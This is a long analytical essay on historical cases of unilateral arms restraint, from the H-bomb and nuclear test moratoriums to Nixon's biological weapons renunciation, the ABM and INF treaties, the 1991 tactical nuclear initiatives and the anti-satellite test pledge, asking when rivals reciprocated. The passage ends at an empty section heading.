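### The hydrogen bomb that America nearly renounced

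After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which uses nuclear fusion and has no fixed limit on its power. A committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised against it. They argued that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate against a Soviet attack, even one with hydrogen bombs, and that the new weapon would be useful mainly for killing civilians in huge numbers. Six of them wanted an unconditional promise never to build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and expected that test explosions would reveal any country that broke it.

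President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950, so any account of what restraint would have led to is counterfactual. Andrei Sakharov, who had been working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb since 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen an American renunciation as either a trick or stupidity, and would have pressed ahead in both cases. The historian David Holloway came to a similar conclusion in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Sakharov was a young physicist at the time and could only guess at Stalin's reasoning, but Soviet work was under way well before Truman decided.

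A rival that continues developing a weapon while a democracy holds back does not necessarily get ahead. In *The Advisors* (1976), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered what would have happened if the United States had delayed its hydrogen bomb program. The Soviet test of August 1953 used some fusion and yielded about 400 kilotons. By then the United States had tested an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons, which it could have built without any hydrogen bomb program. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb in the megaton range until November 1955. York concluded that even if the Americans had waited for the 1953 test before starting in earnest, they would have had a full hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union or not long after.

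A simple check gives a slightly worse answer. The American program took 33 months from Truman's decision to the first full-scale test in November 1952. A program of the same length starting in August 1953 would have ended in May 1956, six months after the Soviet bomb. Better computers might have shortened it. But the key design idea came in 1951 from people who had been working intensively on the problem, and nobody can be sure that it would have come as quickly in a program that started later.

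Being six months behind the Soviet Union on the hydrogen bomb would have mattered little while the United States had far more atomic bombs and more bombers to deliver them. Opponents of the crash program had counted on this margin of safety. If they hoped Stalin would hold back too, they seem to have been wrong, but they were probably right that the country could survive if he didn't.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

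In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty and no inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. The Soviet Union promised not to resume unless the Western powers did.

At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear tests, and it did so the next day. It set off more than 50 explosions in just over two months, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. A series of that size takes months to prepare, and American intelligence had given little warning of it. The explosions could be detected almost immediately, but the lag in detecting the preparations was significant.

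The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks. It did not start a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962, partly because its test organization had run down during the pause. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet tests had brought substantial gains in weaponry, and he ruled out further moratoriums without inspection. The gains did not change the outcome in Berlin or end the American lead in deliverable weapons.

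It isn't clear that the Soviet Union gained more than the United States by resuming nuclear tests. In July 1961, Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note warning that new tests would mainly benefit the United States, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the other guests. Khrushchev seems to have wanted the tests as much for intimidation as for the data. French tests, which began in 1960, gave him a pretext.

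If the United States had kept testing, it would have learned more, but so would the Soviet Union. Instead, both sides stopped testing for almost three years, and in 1963 they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Because of what had gone wrong in 1961, the American military asked, in return for supporting the treaty, for laboratories and test sites that could resume work quickly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty.

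### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He ordered plans to dispose of the stocks and limited future research to defenses such as vaccines. He invited other countries to follow but didn't make his decision depend on whether they did, which makes this the closest case here to pure unilateral restraint.

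Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons seemed to sacrifice little military capability. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, trace it to a review that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, started in May 1969. The president's science advisers reported that biological weapons act slowly, behave unpredictably and don't keep well in storage. The National Security Council judged their "military retaliatory value" to be "not great", as the country had a large and more reliable nuclear arsenal. Officials also worried that other states could easily make them. The use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was also drawing protests at home and at the United Nations. Nixon kept the chemical weapons, which the council valued more.

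Some accounts suggest he gave up more than this. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the program had just "reached fruition" after 25 years. Trials on land and at sea had convinced the Army that it could mount a large-scale attack. Both descriptions can be right, because the weapons probably worked but a country with thousands of nuclear warheads still had little use for them. It also had a reason to discourage them, since a cheap weapon of mass destruction is worth more to a state that can't afford nuclear ones.

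### How the renunciation helped produce a treaty

Nixon's announcement "was supposed to pave the way" for an international ban, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, but the Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, which would have taken much longer.

In August 1970 American diplomats reported signs that Moscow might change its mind, and the next spring Moscow submitted its own draft of a biological weapons treaty. The superpowers submitted identical texts on August 5, 1971, and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Bidgood and Revill write only that the American move appears to have helped bring about the Soviet shift, and their caution is sensible because Moscow also had a worsening quarrel with China and wanted progress in talks on nuclear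 missiles.

The Biological Weapons Convention had very few provisions to prevent cheating. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspections from the British draft.

### Why Soviet officials didn't believe it

Nixon apparently gave Moscow no private notice of his decision to renounce biological weapons, whereas George H. W. Bush briefed Mikhail Gorbachev before announcing his nuclear cuts in 1991. Nixon's administration later tried to prove its sincerity. Reporters watched the Army destroy its stocks, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. Sergei Rogov, who directed Moscow's main institute for the study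 of the United States, later told Western researchers that the Soviet military wouldn't have believed the Americans whatever they did.

Since 1965 the FBI and the Army had been giving Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the United States still had a secret offensive program. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

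Experts disagree about how much damage the deception did, and one of them, Milton Leitenberg, has made two statements about it that seem to conflict. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a history of the program in which he and Raymond Zilinskas wrote that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He added that it does not appear in Soviet Central Committee papers, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Both statements could be true, since a false report might have increased anthrax production without causing the wider program.

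Some Soviet officials also benefited from disbelief that the United States had ended its germ weapons program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from raw reports that the program was over. But military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities because this helped generals get money for the projects they wanted. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that they had to do the same.

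### How the secret program grew

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had a program. By the late 1960s the work had stalled, and Igor Domaradskij, one of the program's scientists, recalled that the military command considered shutting it down. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons pointless, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision might have strengthened their case. The Soviet Union may have come closer to matching American restraint than anyone in Washington knew.

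Two men reversed this. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's backing, had suppressed Soviet genetics for a generation. Ovchinnikov knew how far ahead Western biology was and wanted the money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new medicines but full support for one weapon. Several scientists who knew him said he had no personal interest in germ warfare.

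His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military's biological program and found a reason to keep it in genetic engineering. Smirnov probably argued that the Americans were using it to make deadlier germs in private companies and university laboratories. If so, the closing of their official program proved nothing. Soviet readers had some grounds for suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal had led with an article on "ethnic weapons" that would harm only certain populations, and in the Soviet Union such an article would have meant official approval.

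At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program. It created a nominally civilian organization, Biopreparat, to hide much of the work. The program eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year of receiving the order.

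Neither the deterrence model nor the spiral model fits the Soviet decision very well. Some generals may have feared a secret American lead. There is also some evidence of ambition, since Brezhnev is quoted as telling a 1971 Politburo meeting that the Soviet Union would return to a more aggressive foreign policy by the mid-1980s. But the push came from a scientist who wanted laboratories and a general who wanted to save his program. The records of the decision remain classified, so Zilinskas reconstructed it from interviews, memoirs and what is known about Soviet military planning. In his account, the gap Nixon left played a small part, and Soviet planners were mostly reacting to American advances in biology, which Nixon's decision did not stop.

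### Did the program ever give Moscow a usable advantage?

By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents and the means of delivering them, according to Leitenberg. Its stockpile still consisted of older strains and included none of the genetically engineered ones that had justified the program's expansion. Its bombers could spray germs or drop them in bomblets, but the only part of the United States they could reach with these weapons was Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of germ warheads on intercontinental missiles. The likely targets were therefore Europe and China.

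The weapons might have been useful against those targets. Scientists from the program told Leitenberg and Zilinskas how they thought the military meant to use them, though these were educated guesses, since the scientists had no access to the war plans. Incapacitating germs could have sickened the defenders of ports and airfields in Europe and left the facilities intact for advancing troops. Lethal germs could have offset China's advantage in numbers. The program also developed weapons against livestock and crops, and Zilinskas notes that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared to defend against them.

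The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war. They could have helped it win one, but it couldn't use them for deterrence or bargaining because it denied having them. The main known victims were Soviet citizens. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

Western governments had suspicions after Sverdlovsk, but they got a detailed inside account only when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989, nearly 18 years after the decision to expand. That is about 36 periods in the repeated game with six-month periods, where a bargain between moderately patient states could survive a detection lag of only four. The cheating didn't end quickly after it was discovered. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Gorbachev kept denying that the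 program existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

The United States was protected because it could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, which Nixon had not given up. If he had renounced a weapon with no substitute, 18 years of undetected cheating could have been a disaster.

Keeping the American program would probably not have stopped the Soviet one, and might have helped it. Soviet scientists had been learning from American work for decades. Books by Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the wartime American program, did much to convince Soviet leaders that germ weapons were useful. The Pentagon also carelessly published technical details of its bomblets, which Soviet designers apparently copied. Leitenberg notes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American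 program before 1969. ChinaTalk makes a similar argument about Chinese AI labs. A continuing American program would also have given Smirnov a real threat to point to. The more damaging American mistake may have been signing a treaty with no inspections, although Moscow probably would not have signed one that had them.

### China's missiles and the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. China never joined. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, then head of US Pacific Command, told Congress that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, and that about 95 percent of them would have violated the treaty had China joined. A Pentagon report in 2020 counted more than 1,250 Chinese land-based missiles in the banned range, while the United States had none.

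China gained a usable military advantage. Its missiles can hit American air bases in Japan and Guam, and some are designed to hit ships at sea, which makes it riskier for the United States to defend Taiwan. Anyone could see this advantage growing almost as it happened.

Whether the treaty caused China's missile buildup is less clear. China was adding missiles opposite Taiwan in the 1990s because they were a relatively cheap way to make up for a weaker air force and navy. It would have had the same reason, and perhaps a stronger one, if the United States had also had land-based missiles of its own. The treaty also allowed the United States to put missiles of the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft, and it had thousands of them. It lacked a cheaper launcher that could be hidden on land.

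The United States left the treaty in August 2019, mainly over its accusation that Russia had deployed a banned missile, although officials also cited China. It tested a land-based cruise missile within three weeks but did not deploy a launcher for such missiles to Asia until April 2024, when it sent one to the Philippines. Building the missile was evidently easier than fielding a unit to fire it and finding an ally willing to host it.

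Leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty earlier would have given the United States a head start on deploying missiles in Asia, but it would have had drawbacks in Europe. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The agreement served both sides fairly well for decades, but it did not bind China.

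## When has restraint been matched by rivals?

The INF Treaty is one of several cases in which a rival matched a democracy's restraint. Others include the limits on battleships in 1922 and the cuts to battlefield nuclear weapons in 1991. These rivals often had their own reasons to cut back, so it is harder to tell why they did.

### Battleships, 1921–36

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning fleets they could hardly afford. Japan's navy was taking about a third of the government's budget. On November 12, 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with an offer he had told almost nobody about. The United States would scrap 30 capital ships, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan scrapped ships that he named.

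Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the signatories also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years.

Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables and knew it would settle for 60 if pressed. Japan accepted 60 in exchange for a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without a strong base near Japan, an American fleet would have to fight after a very long voyage, so Japan could defend its home waters with fewer ships. In Jervis's terms, the bargain gave defense the advantage, so the weaker side could tolerate unequal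 fleets.

The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, but at first there was little need for them because battleships took years to build in yards that foreign attachés could watch. The limits on capital ships lasted for almost 15 years. Competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, until a second treaty in 1930 capped cruiser fleets as well. Many Japanese officers thought the fleet ratios humiliating, and an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi months after his government accepted the 1930 terms. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. In 1937 it started building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the old size limit, and hid the ship's dimensions so well that American intelligence underestimated them for years.

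The United States spent much of the treaty period below its limits by choice, and Congress didn't authorize building up to them until 1934. This undercuts the criticism that the treaty caused American weakness in the Pacific in 1941. The ratio was also generous to Japan. American industry was so much larger that an open race would probably have left Japan with far less than three-fifths of the American fleet, as Japan's own navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, recognized in 1921. Leaving the treaty gave Japan a head start, but it couldn't keep up once Congress approved a 70 percent expansion of the navy in a single law in 1940.

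### Kennedy's pause, 1963

On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy said in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also announced talks in Moscow on a test ban. Khrushchev had already agreed to the talks in private letters. The United States gave up little by pausing, since it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn and could go on testing underground.

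Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech in full. On July 2 Khrushchev proposed a ban on all nuclear tests except underground ones, and later that month negotiators finished the treaty in less than two weeks. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni described smaller exchanges that resemble the graduated steps in Osgood's theory. For example, the Soviet Union stopped objecting to UN observers in Yemen, and the United States stopped objecting to full standing for Hungary's UN delegation.

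The earlier moratorium collapsed in 1961, but the 1963 ban survived, partly because it covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Aircraft and ground stations could pick up debris from an atmospheric explosion, but scientists often couldn't tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered three, so the negotiators left underground tests out.

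The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, observed the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests for decades. But both sides continued to develop new warheads through underground testing, so the treaty did more for public health than for arms control. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

Kennedy's pause probably sped up a deal that both sides already wanted. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and Moscow's quarrel with China was getting worse.

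### Why two rivals agreed to stay undefended

By the late 1960s, both superpowers were working on interceptors to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In June 1967 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that such defenses would speed up the arms race. Kosygin found this absurd because he thought defending one's own people was plainly moral.

To illustrate McNamara's argument, suppose two countries, Arden and Brask, each have 1,000 nuclear warheads, and Brask builds 100 interceptors that never miss. If Arden strikes first, 900 warheads still get through, so the interceptors hardly help. But if Brask strikes first and destroys 90 percent of Arden's warheads, its interceptors can stop the remaining 100. The interceptors therefore help Brask most when it attacks first, and Arden has to respond by building more warheads or planning to fire early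 in a crisis. Real interceptors often missed, but a cautious planner on the other side couldn't count on that.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defenses. It allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The two sides used satellites to check compliance, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and set up a commission to hear complaints.

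Moscow had reasons to agree beyond McNamara's arguments. Safeguard, an American defensive system, survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969, and American negotiators used it as a bargaining chip. Soviet leaders also had good reason to fear a race in electronics and computing.

The United States went further than the treaty required by closing its only site in 1976, a few months after completing it. The Soviet Union kept and upgraded the interceptors around Moscow, but this gave it little advantage because 100 interceptors could not stop an American attack with thousands of warheads.

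Opponents of the treaty objected that it hadn't slowed the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles. In 1979 Defense Secretary Harold Brown summed up Soviet behavior as "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Supporters replied that most of the growth came from putting several warheads on each missile, which a companion agreement had failed to ban. They also argued that both sides would have built even more if they had faced defenses.

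Opponents were right that Moscow cheated. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of a country, facing outward, so that nobody could use them to guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Moscow denied the violation until 1989, then agreed to dismantle the radar, which never went into operation. Satellites could find a building of that size within a few years, but the secret Soviet germ program stayed largely hidden for nearly 18 years.

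The most lasting objection to the ABM Treaty was that it left the public exposed to countries that had not signed it. President George W. Bush cited this danger when he gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001. Russia reacted mildly at first, and the two countries signed a new treaty to cut strategic nuclear weapons in May 2002. But when the ABM Treaty ended in June, Russia renounced START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

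In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defenses. Some Russian officials still suggest that such defenses may affect Russia's willingness to stay within treaty limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*. Putin has an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but these weapons are roughly what we would expect if McNamara's argument were right.

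### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hard-liners detained Gorbachev for three days, and American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. They were particularly concerned about tactical nuclear weapons, which are made for battlefield use and include artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles. Thousands of these weapons were spread across a country that was breaking apart.

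On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He took strategic bombers off alert and canceled several new missiles. He said the United States would do all this regardless of the Soviet response, but he listed the steps he hoped Moscow would take.

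According to Bidgood and Revill, the senior American diplomat in Moscow briefed Gorbachev on the news in person that morning, and Bush telephoned him later in the day. Before going on television, Bush also informed NATO allies and spoke to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia.

Gorbachev announced his reply eight days later, on October 5, after first telephoning Bush. The two sets of promises were similar but not identical.

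| Weapons | Bush's pledge | Gorbachev's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missiles | Withdraw and destroy all | Destroy all the warheads |
| Nuclear mines | None | Destroy all |
| Tactical weapons on ships and attack submarines | Remove, destroy many, store the rest | Remove, destroy some, store the rest |
| Air-defense warheads | None | Store, and destroy some |
| Long-range missiles | Take those due for retirement off alert | Take 503 off alert |

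The following January, Yeltsin added percentages. Russia would destroy a third of its naval tactical weapons and half of its air-defense and airborne ones.

Several of Gorbachev's senior officials suspected a trick and had to be persuaded to reply positively. The prospect of saving money helped, as a Soviet official estimated that the October pledges would save about 11 billion roubles. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter) identifies a more urgent motive in the fear of losing control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Both governments were therefore worried about the same weapons for much the same reason.

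The American sacrifice was modest too. Parts of the navy already wanted nuclear cruise missiles off surface ships. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, privately called one of the canceled missiles "a terrible program." Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was less keen, because he and his staff thought tactical weapons abroad reassured allies.

### Promises that nobody could check

The United States had nearly 5,000 tactical nuclear weapons overseas in 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. It completed its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying warheads in 2003. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned all the tactical nuclear weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992, even though the Soviet Union had dissolved. This may have been the most valuable result, since it kept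 thousands of small, portable weapons out of three new states.

What Russia then did with the weapons is much less certain. The initiatives had no inspections, and the speeches never defined their terms. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), points out that the two sides never agreed on data and declared only the proportions they would destroy or store. A rival that doesn't know the starting total can't tell how many weapons a proportion represents.

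Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons. In 2018 Russia's foreign ministry said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent, which would leave between 3,000 and 5,400, depending on the starting figure. The Arms Control Association put the Russian total at about 1,850 in 2017. Either Russia had cut more than it said, or the two figures are counts of different things.

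American judgments of Russia's compliance have also varied. In 2020 the United States concluded that Russia had kept nuclear warheads for its ground forces' short-range missiles, although Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to eliminate those warheads. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that a later State Department report found Russia in compliance with the initiatives.

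In *Can arms control survive this dangerous age of war and rearmament*, Hans Blix, a former head of the UN's nuclear inspectors, calls the 1991–92 initiatives "very successful" and a model for future parallel pledges. He argues that such pledges are easier to agree on than a treaty. But they are also easier to abandon, and in 2023 Putin said that Russia had moved tactical warheads to Belarus, which undid part of the initiatives' clearest achievement. The Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations all tried to negotiate verifiable limits on these weapons and failed.

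Russia still has several times as many tactical nuclear weapons as the United States, which had about 500 in 2016. Russia's tactical weapons may make its nuclear threats over Ukraine somewhat more credible. But it could make similar threats with its long-range missiles, and it would probably have kept more tactical weapons without the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92.

The rivals India and Pakistan each declared a moratorium on nuclear testing after their tests in 1998, and both moratoriums have lasted through several crises. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Rabia Akhtar notes that the two countries nevertheless kept modernizing their forces.

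New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that six days later Russian officials said they would respect its central limits as long as the United States did. In March, Dmitry Stefanovich, another contributor to the annex, thought both sides still seemed to be observing the limits informally.

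### When a democracy declined to follow

In 1985 the roles were reversed when the Soviet Union, an authoritarian state, stopped testing nuclear weapons and the United States continued. Gorbachev announced a moratorium that would begin on August 6 and run to the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. He extended it several times, and it lasted until the United States tested in February 1987. Over those 19 months the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

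President Reagan's advisers thought the offer was propaganda. Gorbachev had sent Reagan a private letter only a day before going public. Some officials also believed the Soviet Union had rushed through an unusual number of tests beforehand. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests, so a mutual halt would stop the Americans from catching up. The United States was partway through building a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet program had slowed.

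Another suspicion was that Moscow wanted to hobble Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for advanced missile defenses. A 1986 Soviet paper lent this some support by discussing how limits on testing could restrain American work on directed-energy weapons. Jack Matlock, Reagan's ambassador in Moscow, also recalled that officials who remembered Khrushchev's sudden return to testing in 1961 were determined "never to be taken in again." The broken moratorium was therefore still causing distrust more than 20 years after the tests.

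The United States kept testing nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union paused. The tests gave it data but no visible leverage over Moscow. Gorbachev gained something from his restraint even though Washington didn't match it. In the summer of 1986 he let private American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, and American and Soviet experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground nuclear explosions.

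Bidgood and Revill credit the moratorium with helping to revive the subject. But the Reagan administration had proposed visits to test sites as early as 1984, so some of the revival might have happened anyway.

Russia made another unsuccessful offer in 2019, when it said it would not deploy land-based intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. Stefanovich argues that this slowed the missile race in Europe somewhat until Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. NATO governments saw little value in the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the banned missile that led Washington to leave the INF Treaty.

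### The pledge against anti-satellite tests

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct such destructive tests, known as direct-ascent anti-satellite tests.

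By late 2023, 37 countries had made the same pledge, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and every member of the European Union. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in resolution 77/41 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. Their restraint mattered most because they are the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, but none of the three had made the pledge.

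Russia and China objected that the pledge lets the United States keep its missiles and ignores other ways of attacking satellites. They preferred their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which Washington had rejected as unverifiable and too narrow, since it would allow ground-based weapons. The United States also had less to learn from another test because it had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite. Reagan had made nearly the same point when he complained about Gorbachev's moratorium.

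No country carried out such a test in the two years after the pledge, but this is weak evidence that the pledge worked. Only four such tests took place between 2007 and 2021. At that rate, there would be about a 59 percent chance of no tests in any two-year period.

The pledge could still become a norm. Sarah Erickson, in Bidgood and Revill's annex, notes that 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed it, and that Italy suggested discussing a legally binding version in 2025. Tong Zhao, another contributor, thinks Moscow and Beijing now oppose sensible proposals partly because they come from Washington. He recommends letting countries outside the rivalry take the lead. The United States would then have to give up the credit, which may be difficult for a government that also wants to be seen as a leader.

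### What makes a rival reciprocate?

Bidgood and Revill compared Gorbachev's moratorium, Bush's initiatives and Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. If a state wants its rival to reciprocate, they advise it to act when both are at similar stages of military modernization, and to choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. They also recommend telling the rival privately before telling the public, to build trust. They suspect that nuclear restraint has poor prospects now because the nuclear powers are all modernizing, but that its prospects may improve once modernization levels off.

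The study presents its eight insights as hypotheses, since three cases, all American or Soviet, can't establish general rules. It also has more explanations than cases to test them on. In 1991 relations were warm, both arsenals had stopped growing and the leaders knew each other, while in 1985 none of this was true. Any of these factors could explain the different outcomes. According to the study, the influence of weapons development on the 1991 initiatives "remains unclear."

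The naval offer of 1921 and Kennedy's pause provide a rough further check.

| Step | Similar stage of arming? | Costly or hard to reverse? | Private notice | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes, 1921 | Yes, both in the middle of large programs | Yes | Almost none | Yes |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Yes, both had just finished a test series | No | For the talks | Yes |
| Gorbachev, 1985 | No | No | One day | No |
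| Bush, 1991 | Yes, both had finished a build-up | Yes | Same day | Mostly |

Private notice doesn't explain the results well. Hughes surprised everyone and succeeded, and Bush succeeded after giving Gorbachev less warning than Gorbachev had given Reagan. The personal briefing and the telephone call may have mattered more than the timing, or Bush and Gorbachev may have trusted each other by then. The size of the sacrifice doesn't match the results perfectly either, since Kennedy succeeded but gave up little. The only condition that fits all four cases is that the rivals were at similar stages of arming. But Hughes acted at the height of a build-up, so restraint evidently doesn't have to wait until modernization levels off.

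### Restraint, or bankruptcy and strength?

Advocates of competition can accept all of these successes and still deny that restraint caused them. Japan agreed to limits in 1922 when it was short of money and could not match American shipyards. The Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defenses after the Senate voted to build an American system. By 1991 the Soviet economy was collapsing. On this view, American strength made these rivals willing to stop, and restraint only set the terms.

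Much of this is true, especially for the naval and ABM treaties, where the United States traded away programs it was visibly able to build. If it had canceled them beforehand, it would have had less to offer. But poverty by itself doesn't make a state disarm. The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons program in the 1970s despite its economic troubles, and North Korea built nuclear weapons while its people went hungry. In 1991 Gorbachev had strong reasons to cut tactical nuclear weapons, but some of his officials distrusted the idea. Bush's offer gave him something to show them and probably affected which weapons he cut and how quickly.

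Nuclear testing allows a more direct comparison because Gorbachev tried a moratorium twice. His reply to Bush in October 1991 included a new one-year moratorium. This time members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to stop American testing, and Bush signed it a year later. The United States was then the strongest country in the world and the Soviet Union had just collapsed, so neither bankruptcy nor fear of Russian strength can explain why America stopped testing too. It had finished most of its new weapons and saw much less need for tests than in 1985.

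## What do comparisons across many cases, and experiments, show?

Historians mostly write about rivalries in which something dramatic happened, such as a betrayal or a famous bargain, and less about cases in which a democracy canceled a program and its rival did nothing. Well-known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often restraint goes wrong. Researchers can try to correct for this by studying every case that meets a set criterion, but the answer then depends heavily on the criterion they choose.

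The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases in 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent looked at great powers that had fallen in the economic rankings since 1870, and found war near the time of the change in at most four of 18 cases. The two methods give war rates of 75 percent and at most 22 percent, respectively.

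### Great powers in decline

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, studied whether great powers retrenched when they faced what the researchers called acute relative decline. They included a great power if it lost a place in the ranking by share of economic output and the change lasted at least five years.

*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, the researchers' own summary published by the Belfer Center, reports that great powers retrenched, or cut back their commitments, in 11 to 15 of 18 cases of decline. States that fell faster retrenched more, and democracies were about as likely to retrench as other states. In one to four of the cases, war broke out around the time the state fell in rank. Declining powers were 25 percent less likely than the average great power to be in a dispute and 26 percent less likely to start one.

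| Average change over five years | Declining powers | Other great powers |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | −0.8% | +2.1% |
| Military spending | +2.2% | +8.4% |

Much of this retrenchment was mild. The average declining power still increased its military spending, but more slowly than other great powers did.

Six of the 15 states that retrenched won back their old rank, and none of the three that refused to retrench did. This is weak evidence for retrenchment because the second group is so small. If retrenchment made no difference and six of the 18 states recovered at random, all six would be retrenchers about 27 percent of the time.

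The states that retrenched may have been the ones that could do so safely. MacDonald and Parent themselves argue that a declining power retrenches more readily when it has capable allies, doesn't fear invasion, and can leave one region without weakening its position in another. A state with those advantages would probably have done fairly well under any policy.

### The revised set and its critics

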